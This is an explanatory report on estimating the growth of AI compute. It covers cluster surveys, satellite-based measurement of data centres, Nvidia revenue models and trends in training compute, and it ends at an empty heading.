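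The growth trend depends mainly on whether the list includes the very largest clusters, where coverage is better. The researchers could name a confirmed or plausible cluster for about half of the 25 largest known training runs. If they missed the same proportion of big clusters every year, smaller ones would have taken their places in the top ten, and the trend line would be too low throughout but have the right slope. The slope would be wrong only if owners became more or less secretive over time. This may have happened, because China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022, and companies, which publish less than governments, replaced them as owners of the largest machines.

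Some evidence suggests that the list missed at least one very large site. The largest cluster on the list in June 2024 was Meta's, with 24,576 H100s. Epoch AI later estimated that Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100-equivalents by that August. Papillion may not have been a single cluster, but even a third of it would have been about as large as Meta's.

Other errors affect the slope less. A cluster's starting date is usually the date it was first reported, which Pilz and colleagues expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. A delay that stays about the same every year wouldn't change the slope. Some chip counts are guesses because owners give only vague figures, such as "thousands of MI300X GPUs".

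A more basic problem is that the size of a single cluster may not show how much computing power a developer can use, because one training run can be spread across several clusters. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 this way, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. As this becomes more common, the size of the largest cluster limits the largest training run less.

### Measuring data centres from above

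Epoch AI's newer survey depends less on what owners choose to announce. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they contain AI hardware and share a hardware owner or operator. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart and needn't be networked together. At the end of November 2026, the survey's database had 99 data centres, with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment.

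Locating a site can require combining several sources. After reading in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation.

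Once the researchers have found a site, they usually estimate its computing power in three steps, which Epoch AI describes in a methodology guide:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

H100-equivalents = chips × H100-equivalents per chip

IT power is the electricity available to the chips, servers and network, excluding cooling. The equipment overhead is a multiplier on the AI chips' power that accounts for everything else in the servers and network, and is about 1.74 for many chip types. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power would therefore hold about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

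The first step can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. Where other figures were available, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of them, but this isn't a fully independent test because the researchers had tuned the model partly to the same data. They expect their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

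The model can also fail badly. The researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside.

The step from power to chips is less certain. A few owners disclose what they have installed. For other sites, Epoch AI infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. If the chips are a generation older than that, the compute estimate could be much too high even if the power estimate is right.

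Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the survey covered about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide when it opened in November 2025, from 13 sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of this research, gives 44% from 86 sites for September 2026. By 3 December the estimate, which relies on Epoch AI's figures for chip sales, was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the increase in coverage came from finding sites that already existed, so the growth of the database's total is a poor measure of how fast AI compute is growing worldwide.

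Adding up the sites' past capacity from a single edition wouldn't solve this, because Epoch AI includes only data centres that start operating in 2024 or later, with a few exceptions. The sum would leave out most older sites, so it would start too low and make growth look too fast.

### The records since 2024

Epoch AI therefore uses the database mainly to track the largest data centre at any given time. Its researchers have searched hardest for big sites, so they probably know of most that have held the record. The trend in the largest site's computing power is the 3.3× a year worked out earlier. Epoch AI fitted it in June 2026 to ten past observations, nine of which appear in the published table.

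In September Epoch AI did the same for IT power. The record rose from 237 megawatts at Papillion in August 2024 to 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in June 2026. A fit to six records gives growth of 2.3× a year (1.9–2.7), or a doubling every ten months.

Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, which is roughly the yearly gain in compute per watt. The figure is approximate because the records for compute and power can belong to different sites. In October 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta took the compute record with 321 megawatts, while Amazon's New Carlisle site already had 398. The power trend is closer to what the researchers can observe, since the compute trend also depends on identifying the chips correctly.

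### Why a series of records is fragile

With only nine points, the estimated growth factor depends heavily on the first two or three. Refitting the line without the records of August and September 2024 lowers it from 3.3× to 2.8×. A missed site could have a larger effect. If a data centre with 150,000 H100-equivalents, unknown to Epoch AI, had already been running in August 2024, the first two entries on the list, of 80,000 and 100,000, would not have been records. Replacing them with that site lowers the growth factor to 2.5×. There is no evidence that this particular site existed, but Epoch AI thinks the series is probably missing at least one point, perhaps a large site outside the United States.

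The record also rises in jumps, so growth over any one year depends heavily on the starting date. It rose 4.7× in calendar 2025, but only 2.35× in the twelve months from 17 February 2025, the day Colossus doubled to 200,000 chips.

The points aren't independent either. All nine compute records come from five sites, and three of the nine are from New Carlisle. If the researchers misjudged the chips or cooling there, all three records are wrong in the same direction.

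Picking the largest estimate also tends to make the records too high. Every estimate contains some error, and a site is more likely to rank first if Epoch AI has overestimated it than if it has underestimated it. This bias may have grown over time and made the slope too steep, because many more large sites were running in 2026 than in 2024, and a larger pool is more likely to include a large overestimate.

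Epoch AI ran simulations to test how much measurement error could matter. For compute, it randomly changed the sizes and dates of all the sites 1,000 times, each time picking out the records again and refitting the line. The middle 90% of the results ran from 2.3× to 5.1×. For power, it ran 10,000 simulations but kept the same six records in each, reasoning that choosing them again would favour sites whose values had randomly gone up. These gave 1.5× to 2.9×. By that reasoning, the compute simulations are biased upward, and the 5.1× in particular is probably too high. The power simulations are biased downward, because random changes to the dates flatten the slope.

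The estimates also change from month to month. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed New Carlisle first, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at 946. By the end of the month, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. Plans for future sites are even less reliable. In June, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to reach a million H100-equivalents by October, but its November estimate was 770,000.

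Those plans are also the main evidence for a slowdown. The three sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 would have only about half the power that the trend predicts. A trend line with one bend fits the past and planned records together better than a straight line does, and it shows growth slowing from 2.3× to 1.5× a year after the bend. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence at most, because it rests on only five planned records and construction schedules often change.

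### Comparing the two surveys

| | Pilz and colleagues | Epoch AI, data centres |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one machine | AI chips on one contiguous campus | Nearby buildings with one owner or operator, networked or not |
| Main evidence | Announcements, news, existing lists | Satellite images, permits, disclosures |
| Period of the trend | January 2019 to March 2025 | August 2024 to May 2026 |
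| Points in the regression | 57 | 9 or 10 |
| Selection | Ten largest at start-up | Largest only |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Share of world compute covered | 10–20% | 26% in March 2026 |
| Growth factor per year | 2.5× (2.4–2.7) | 3.3× (2.3–5.1 in simulations) |

The last row is weak evidence that growth has accelerated, from 2.5× a year before 2025 to 3.3× since. The lower end of the simulated range is below 2.5×, and the two surveys differ in almost everything, not only the period they cover. All the record-holding data centres belong to companies, so the fairer comparison is with the company clusters in the older survey. Those grew 2.7× a year at 16 bits and 3.0× in their fastest format, which leaves only a small gap. Power grew 2.2× a year for company clusters in the older survey and 2.3× for the largest site in the newer one.

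The largest site has nevertheless outgrown the older trend. Colossus had 200,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. Growth of 2.5× a year from that level would have given about 1 million by late November 2026, and growth of 3.0× about 1.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 1.475 million by then, close to the 1.4 million given by extending the line fitted in June. The line for power was slightly less accurate, giving nearly 1,400 megawatts against an estimated 1,246. Both checks cover only a few months and use the same database as the trends, so they can't detect a large site that Epoch AI has missed.

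## Combining Nvidia's revenue with a sample of clusters

Nvidia's accounts show how much its customers spend, but not which chips they buy. Cluster lists give that detail for some owners, but miss most of the world's chips. In early 2025, Epoch AI combined the two to estimate the installed compute of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Its estimate for the end of 2024 was about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, equivalent to 4 million H100s. The total had grown 2.3× a year since 2019, with a 90% interval of 2.2× to 2.5×.

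The estimate excludes Nvidia's gaming chips and all other companies' chips, so its growth factor applies to Nvidia rather than to the world as a whole. Epoch AI noted at the time that Google's TPUs might provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips.

### From known clusters to all Nvidia chips

The calculation has seven steps:

1. Epoch AI takes the cluster list from Pilz and colleagues and counts the chips of each model that started operating each month. It drops clusters with no known date, chip model or chip count. If an owner has replaced a cluster's chips, the old ones leave the count.
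2. It multiplies each count by a price, which starts at the launch price and falls 30% a year. This gives the spending visible in the list.
3. It shifts Nvidia's revenue three months later to allow for delivery and installation, so it compares revenue from July to September with clusters that started up from October to December.
4. It assumes that 80% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from chips and the rest from networking equipment. It divides the chip revenue by the visible spending. The list accounts for only about 20% of the money, so the result is typically around five.
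5. It multiplies the count of every chip model by that number. This assumes that the unseen clusters bought the same mix of chips that quarter as the known ones.
6. It converts the chips to 16-bit FLOP/s using their rated speeds, adds up the quarters and subtracts chips that have probably failed.
7. It fits an exponential trend to the running total. A straight line through the logarithms of the 24 published quarterly totals, from early 2019 to late 2024, does give 2.33× a year.

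For a single quarter, before any failures, this reduces to

compute added = chip revenue × average FLOP/s per dollar

The average weights each chip model by its share of the spending in the known clusters. The list of clusters therefore affects the result only through its mix of chips.

Suppose that in one quarter Nvidia sells an old chip that runs at 0.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $10,000 and a new one that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $30,000. Its data-centre revenue is $7.5 billion, of which $6 billion comes from chips. The middle column shows the estimate from the known clusters. The last column shows the estimate after researchers find one more cluster, with 20,000 new chips.

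| | Original list | One more cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Old chips on the list | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| New chips on the list | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Visible spending | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Chip revenue ÷ visible spending | 5 | 3.33 |
| Old chips, scaled up | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| New chips, scaled up | 100,000 | 133,000 |
| Compute added (FLOP/s) | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.73 × 10²⁰ |

The extra cluster doubles the number of new chips on the list, but the estimate increases by only 8%. Total spending stays at $6 billion, and the new chips' share of it rises from a half to two-thirds. If the researchers had found twice as many chips of both models, the estimate wouldn't have changed.

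### Failed and retired chips

Epoch AI assumes that chip lifetimes follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Under this assumption, about 9% of chips fail within three years, half within five and 91% within seven.

The mean is a compromise between two very different failure rates. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) studied the 18,688 Nvidia GPUs of the Titan supercomputer over six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while Meta was training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. That works out to one failure per GPU every nine years:

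16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 268 failures ≈ 3,300 days

Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds on a chip's lifetime because not every failure destroys the chip. The figures also depend on what counts as a failure. Tom's Hardware attributes 148 of the interruptions in Meta's run to GPU failures, which would give a figure of 16 years instead of nine. But the same article reports an unnamed Google architect's estimate that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years.

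Evidence from older supercomputers suggests that chips last longer than that. Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the GPUs in Titan's best-cooled section still worked after three years. After six years, between just over 60% and more than 90% of the GPUs in that section still worked, depending on their position in the rack. Epoch AI's curve puts survival at only 25% after six years. But new chips draw much more power than Titan's did, which may wear them out sooner.

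Owners may also switch off chips that still work. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the analyst Brightman in which an H100 makes a $36,000 profit in its second year and loses over $4,400 in its fourth. Newer chips do far more computing per watt, and electricity is scarce, so Brightman puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. Epoch AI's calculation removes replaced chips in known clusters but doesn't otherwise model this kind of retirement.

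Chip life has little effect on the growth factor, whichever of these figures is right. If the number of chips ever sold, measured in computing power, grows by a constant factor g each year, then

share that is more than L years old = 1 ÷ gᴸ

If installed compute grows 2.3× a year, chips more than three years old make up 1 ÷ 2.3³, or 8%, of the total. Removing them lowers the total by 8% at every date, so the growth rate doesn't change. If chip lifetimes follow a bell curve, the loss is larger than with a fixed lifetime of the same mean, because some chips fail early. It is about 3% of the total for a mean life of five years and 18% for a mean of three.

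Epoch AI uses the same formula for second-hand chips, which the list may count twice when they reappear in a new cluster. If owners keep chips for three years before selling them, second-hand chips can add at most a twelfth to the total. Chip life would matter much more if growth slowed sharply. At 1.3× a year, 46% of the computing power ever sold would be more than three years old, so estimating the stock would require knowing how long chips last.

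### The sensitivity tests

Epoch AI repeated the calculation with different assumptions, changing one at a time:

| Change | Growth factor | Total (10²¹ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3× | 4 |
| Prices fall by 10% to 40% a year, not 30% | 2.3–2.4× | 3–5 |
| Delay of one or six months, not three | 2.3–2.4× | 3–5 |
| Mean chip life of three years, not five | 2.3× | 3 |
| Mean chip life of nine years, not five | 2.3× | 4 |
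| Largest cluster dropped in each quarter | 2.4× | 4 |
| Annual data, not quarterly | 2.1× | 4 |

The estimated total can change by 25% while the growth factor hardly changes. For price assumptions, this is likely because Nvidia replaces its main chip every two or three years, so the age of the chips it sells stays roughly the same over time. Assuming a faster price decline therefore raises the estimated number of chips by a similar percentage at every date.

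Using annual instead of quarterly data changes the growth estimate the most, to 2.1×, which is outside the 90% interval. The difference probably comes from calculating the mix and the scaling once a year instead of every quarter. Fitting fewer points doesn't explain it, since a line through only the year-end values of the quarterly series still gives 2.3×.

The quarterly mix of chips can be erratic. In the third quarter of 2020, the published series gains V100s but no A100s. In the fourth, the A100 total rises tenfold and the V100 total barely changes. Nvidia's real sales can hardly have switched so abruptly. More likely, the list had only a few clusters for each quarter, and these happened to use one chip or the other.

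### What the bootstrap covers

The interval of 2.2× to 2.5× comes from a bootstrap, a method for estimating how much a result depends on which items are in the sample. Epoch AI made 500 new lists of clusters, each as long as the original, by drawing clusters from the original at random and returning each one before the next draw. Some clusters appear several times in a new list, and about 37% don't appear at all. Epoch AI calculated the growth factor and total from each list. The middle 90% of the totals ran from 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

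All 500 calculations use the same revenue, launch prices, price decline, delivery delay and chip life. Nvidia's revenue fixes the spending, so a new list of clusters can change only the mix of chips. This helps explain why the interval is so narrow. The interval for the total is narrower than the range of 3 to 5 × 10²¹ that Epoch AI got by changing only the price decline.

The bootstrap also can't correct for an unrepresentative list. If the list contains no clusters with a particular chip, none of the 500 new lists will either. Similarly, if pollsters call only landlines, resampling the answers shows how much the result could vary by chance, but not how people who have only mobile phones would have answered.

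### Do the unseen clusters have the same chips?

Pilz and colleagues warn that the chip types in their list are probably not representative. The list covers H100s better than A100s. It includes no H20s and less than 1.5% of the A800s and H800s, the versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia sold in China until October 2023.

How much this matters depends on how much computing power each chip provides per dollar. At the prices Epoch AI now uses for 2023, $1,000 bought about 26 trillion 16-bit operations a second in A100s, or about 32 trillion in H100s. Suppose customers split their spending equally between the two chips, and the list included 12% of the A100s and 28% of the H100s. The list would then show 70% of the money going to H100s, but the estimate of computing power would be less than 5% too high. Missing the A800s and H800s matters even less, since they have the same rated speeds as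 the A100 and H100 and were sold at similar prices.

The H20 causes a larger error per dollar, because $1,000 spent on H20s bought only 12 trillion operations a second. Nvidia sold about 640,000 H20s in the first nine months of 2024, for roughly $7.8 billion. Counting that money as spending on H100s adds 276,000 H100-equivalents instead of 95,000. The excess is just under 5% of the total.

Cheap chips are also nearly absent from Epoch AI's series, which isn't surprising, since the list contains only large clusters. The L40s in the series have the combined speed of only about 440 H100s, although Nvidia may have sold billions of dollars' worth of L40s.

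Epoch AI's later database allows a more direct test, because it takes the mix of chips from Nvidia's earnings commentary. For the H100 and its close relatives, the two methods agree well. The 2025 series has the equivalent of 3.0 million H100s in operation at the end of 2024, and the database's chip-by-chip table lists 3.0 million H100s, H200s and H800s sold by the end of September 2024. The series was further behind in the third quarter of 2023, with about 200,000 against the table's 290,000, probably because owners announce new clusters late. These chips provide 77% of the series' final total, so the level for the end of 2024 looks sound. Since both methods start from Nvidia's revenue, their agreement doesn't test the revenue figures.

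The A100 figures are much further apart. From early 2022 to its peak, the series gains the equivalent of about 1.9 million A100s, while the later database lists 1.0 million A100s and A800s sold from February 2022 onwards. Differences in how the two methods split revenue among chips can't explain most of this gap, because both assign nearly all of Nvidia's 2022 chip revenue to A100s.

Prices can explain it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2023 (roughly February 2022 to January 2023) was $15.0 billion, 80% of which is $12 billion. With the three-month shift, the series gains about 1.7 million A100s from that $12 billion, which implies an average price of about $7,000. Epoch AI now uses $10,000 to $15,000 for the same period. A decline of 30% a year halves a chip's price within two years, but later evidence doesn't support such a steep fall. Epoch AI's current central prices for the H100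 and H200 drop by only 8–9% a year, from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025.

The chip share of revenue wasn't constant either. Epoch AI now estimates that it was 75% in 2022. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results*, "Compute" made up 82% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2024 and 90% in the quarter to October 2024. Assuming a constant 80% therefore overstates chip spending by about 7% in 2022 and understates it by about 11% in late 2024, which makes growth look slower than it was.

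Even the A100 error has little effect on the six-year trend. Replacing the series' A100 additions since early 2022 with those in the later database, and refitting the line, lowers the growth factor from 2.33× to about 2.2×. The total for the end of 2024 falls by roughly 7%.

The later database starts in 2022, so it can't be used to test the first three years of the trend. In 2019, governments and universities still owned most of the computing power on the cluster list. If companies were buying a different mix of Nvidia chips at the time, the starting level and the slope are both wrong. The chip share of revenue was also probably above 80% before Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox, in a deal agreed in 2019. If so, the series starts too low and slightly overstates growth.

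## Growth in the compute used for training runs

The highest published growth factors come from counting the operations developers use to train their models, rather than the chips they own. Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for the largest language models grows 5× a year, about twice its figure for Nvidia's chips. Both figures can be right because training compute also depends on how long each run lasts and what share of the world's chips it uses.

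### Two ways to estimate one run

The first method counts the arithmetic. A language model consists of parameters, numbers that the training process adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all:

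training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Aitower's *Compute FLOPs* uses this formula to calculate that the training took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. In some newer models, each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula counts only the parameters in that part.

The second method starts from the hardware:

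training compute = chips × time × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that chips achieve. They fall short because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (leo1oel, 2026) calculates that an H100 running at its rated 16-bit speed could perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take about nine days to repeat GPT-3's training.

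Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez applied both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018). Image networks use the same parameter on many parts of a picture, so the first method counts the multiplications per image instead of the parameters. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion for each of 1.2 million images, and went through the whole set 90 times:

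1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 6 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Its developers reported that training took five to six days on two gaming chips, each with a rated speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33% utilisation:

2 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The match is partly luck, since assuming 50% utilisation would have given 7.5 × 10¹⁷. For a project that trained 12,800 small networks, the two methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of 1.4. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

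Epoch AI adopted both methods for its database, as its paper *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* explains. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the developer has published enough detail, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% utilisation for large language models and 40% for other models.

### Models with few published details

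Many leading developers no longer publish their models' size or the amount of training data. For GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI grades each entry in its database and attaches a 90% interval to each grade. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is graded "Speculative", so its interval runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is twice GPT-3's training compute, and the high end exceeds that of Grok 4, the largest known run. The grade reflects the least certain of a model's recorded values, so the compute estimate may be more reliable than the grade suggests.

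When there are no usable reports about the hardware, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose training compute is known, then reads off how much compute would produce the score of the model in question. It combines the results from many tests. For the leading models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models that used compute at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family.

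These curves go out of date when developers find ways to improve scores without much more compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which gain much of their ability in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text (pre-training). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. A curve fitted to older models could therefore overestimate a reasoning model's training compute by up to a factor of ten.

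Developers sometimes give a limit on a model's training compute instead of a number. The business professor Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

Errors that grow over time would distort the trend. If the estimates were right in 2020 but three times too high by 2026, measured growth of 5× per year would correspond to true growth of about 4.2× per year.

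### From tenfold growth to fivefold

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5× a year, which they rounded to 10×. Their sample was a small set of well-known results, ending with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

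The trend didn't last. GPT-3 came out 2.6 years after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute, whereas growth of 11.5× a year would have meant an increase of nearly 600×. AlphaGo Zero, the last system in the trend, was unusual because most of its compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the training compute of models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. The fit shows that after 2018, growth slowed to 4.2× a year. It excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3× a year. They flatten the later part of the line because they come just before the bend, whereas they made the trend steeper in the 2018 analysis because they came at the end of the series.

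| Models | Period | Growth factor per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known large results (OpenAI) | 2012–2018 | 11.5× |
| Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| The same, allowing a sudden jump at the bend | 2018–May 2024 | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) |
| Ten largest, with the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |
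| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× (4–6) |

Training compute for language models grew even faster before 2020, when they still used much less than the largest systems of other kinds. Across all notable language models from June 2017 to May 2024, it grew 9.5× a year. Sevilla and Roldán think this rate mostly reflects language models catching up with those larger systems, so it is a poor guide to growth at the frontier.

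They also tested their result by projecting growth forward from GPT-3. The largest training run would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, if compute had grown 4× a year, and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it had grown 5× a year. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute falls between these figures, but it is far too uncertain to show which rate is more accurate.

The current estimate, in the last row of the table, comes from the version of Epoch AI's dashboard updated on 5 November 2026. It gives growth of 5× a year and a total increase of about 10,000× since 2020. The record for the largest publicly known run has grown more slowly, rising about 1,700× from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4.3× a year. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had grown 5× a year from there, it would have passed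 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Developers may well have trained models that large without saying so, so the lack of a new public record isn't good evidence of a slowdown. But there is also little direct evidence that growth of 5× a year continued after early 2025.

### The largest models and the best ones

These trends follow the models with the most training compute, which aren't always the most capable. GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied training compute by more than 50 over that period. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according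 to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

Training compute figures also normally cover only the final run, while developers use far more compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost somewhat less than $500 million. OpenAI's total research compute could therefore grow in a year when its largest training run shrank.

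It isn't always clear which compute counts toward a training run. If a large model generates the training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total should arguably include the compute that went into the larger one. Epoch AI raises this problem but doesn't settle it.

### Comparing training runs with clusters

Pilz and colleagues checked whether their list of clusters fits the growth in training compute. They turned each training run into the cluster speed it would have needed:

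needed speed = training compute ÷ (run length × utilisation)

The estimates all assume 40% utilisation. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that lasted 100 days would need hardware with a total rated speed of 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is about 146,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision.

From 2019 to early 2025, the computing speed required for the largest training runs grew 3.4× a year, while the speed of leading company clusters, measured in their fastest number format, grew 3.0× a year. Run length grew 1.4× a year. Multiplying cluster growth by run-length growth gives 4.2× a year, the same as Sevilla and Roldán's trend for training compute. Pilz and colleagues conclude that clusters have kept pace with training.

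The difference between the growth rates of 3.4× and 3.0× was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 18% of the time. This doesn't mean that the rates are probably equal, because with few data points and a lot of scatter, even a large real difference can fail to reach significance.

If the test was a standard two-sided one, its p-value implies with 90% confidence that the ratio of needed speed to cluster speed was multiplied by between about 0.97 and 1.32 each year. Over six years, that could mean anything from a slight fall in the ratio to a fivefold rise. The central estimates of annual growth, 3.4× for needed speed and 3.0× for cluster speed, imply that the ratio doubled. The data are therefore compatible with equal growth, but also with training runs using a rapidly growing share of the largest clusters.

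The computing speed a training run needs is also uncertain because developers often don't disclose how long the run took. When the length was undisclosed, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the trend in other large models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found durations for only 19 of 42 frontier language models. The computing speed used in those 19 runs grew 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3× to 4.3×.

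In the period Pilz and colleagues studied, the leading company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. Grok 4, which was released later, doesn't seem to fit this pattern. Training it on all of Colossus at 40% utilisation would have taken 72 days at 16 bits, or 36 days at 8 bits. Colossus would have had ten times the necessary speed only if the run had lasted between one and two years.

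### Why training compute can outgrow the stock of chips

The compute in the largest training run is the product of installed compute, the share of it that works on the run, the run's length and its utilisation. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth of training compute = growth of installed compute × growth of share × growth of run length × growth of utilisation

If installed compute is measured in FLOP/s at a fixed number format, switching to a shorter format for training is another factor in the growth of training compute. Training compute can grow faster than the installed stock as long as at least one factor other than the stock keeps rising.

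For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that speed per chip grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and training time 1.53×. Utilisation rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with data on it. Multiplying the first two factors shows that computing power per run grew 2.4× a year, barely faster than Nvidia's installed compute at 2.3×. By this estimate, longer runs explain most of the gap in growth between training compute and the stock of chips. But the higher figure of 3.4× from Pilz and colleagues would mean that the largest run's share of Nvidia's computing power also grew, by almost 1.5× a year if the number format stayed the same. It is unclear how fast the share rose, because the two estimates use different models and many entries lack data on chips or duration.

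Longer runs will probably stop helping first. A developer who starts a run now gives up the better chips and algorithms that would be available later. In the model that Epoch AI uses, algorithms improve 3× a year and computing power per dollar 1.35×, which together make 4.05×. If the model has to be ready by a fixed date, a run of L years must start L years earlier, with older technology. The result is then proportional to

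L ÷ 4.05ᴸ

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Longer runs would produce a worse model by the same date. Given uncertainty in the rates of progress, the 90% interval for the best length is about 6 to 14 months. Frontier runs have become 1.4× longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the best length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

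Utilisation has less room to rise. An increase from 30% to 50% multiplies a run's compute by 1.7, but only once, and a run that now achieves 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5 by reaching 100%.

Number formats with fewer bits can provide a few more one-time gains. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP in any format, so each halving of the bits can roughly double recorded training compute without new chips. The halving can't continue for long, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values and a 2-bit number has four.

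The share of the world's chips has the most room to grow. The 146,000 H100s in the 100-day example would have been less than 4% of Nvidia's installed compute at the end of 2024. Growing 1.5× a year, that share would take about eight years to reach 100%. Developers would run short of chips much sooner, because they also need them for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their compute grew 4× a year while the world's grew 3×, their share would double in two and a half years and exceed 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's. To keep growing 4× a year, they would then need spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, even after accounting for cheaper computing power.

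## How the period, the quantity and the unit change the growth factor

Epoch AI has published several estimates of how fast the world's supply of chips is growing, based on its database of chip sales. In January 2026, it reported growth of 3.3× a year since 2022. In May, it estimated that the world's stock had grown about 3× in 2025 and that additions to the stock had grown 2.7×. In October, it reported growth of 2.5× a year since 2024, after roughly 6× in 2023.

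These figures are consistent with each other. Only the 3× describes installed compute. The January and October trends measure additions, because both use the computing power sold in each quarter. The 2.7× also measures additions, but it compares two whole years instead of fitting a line.

### An invented example

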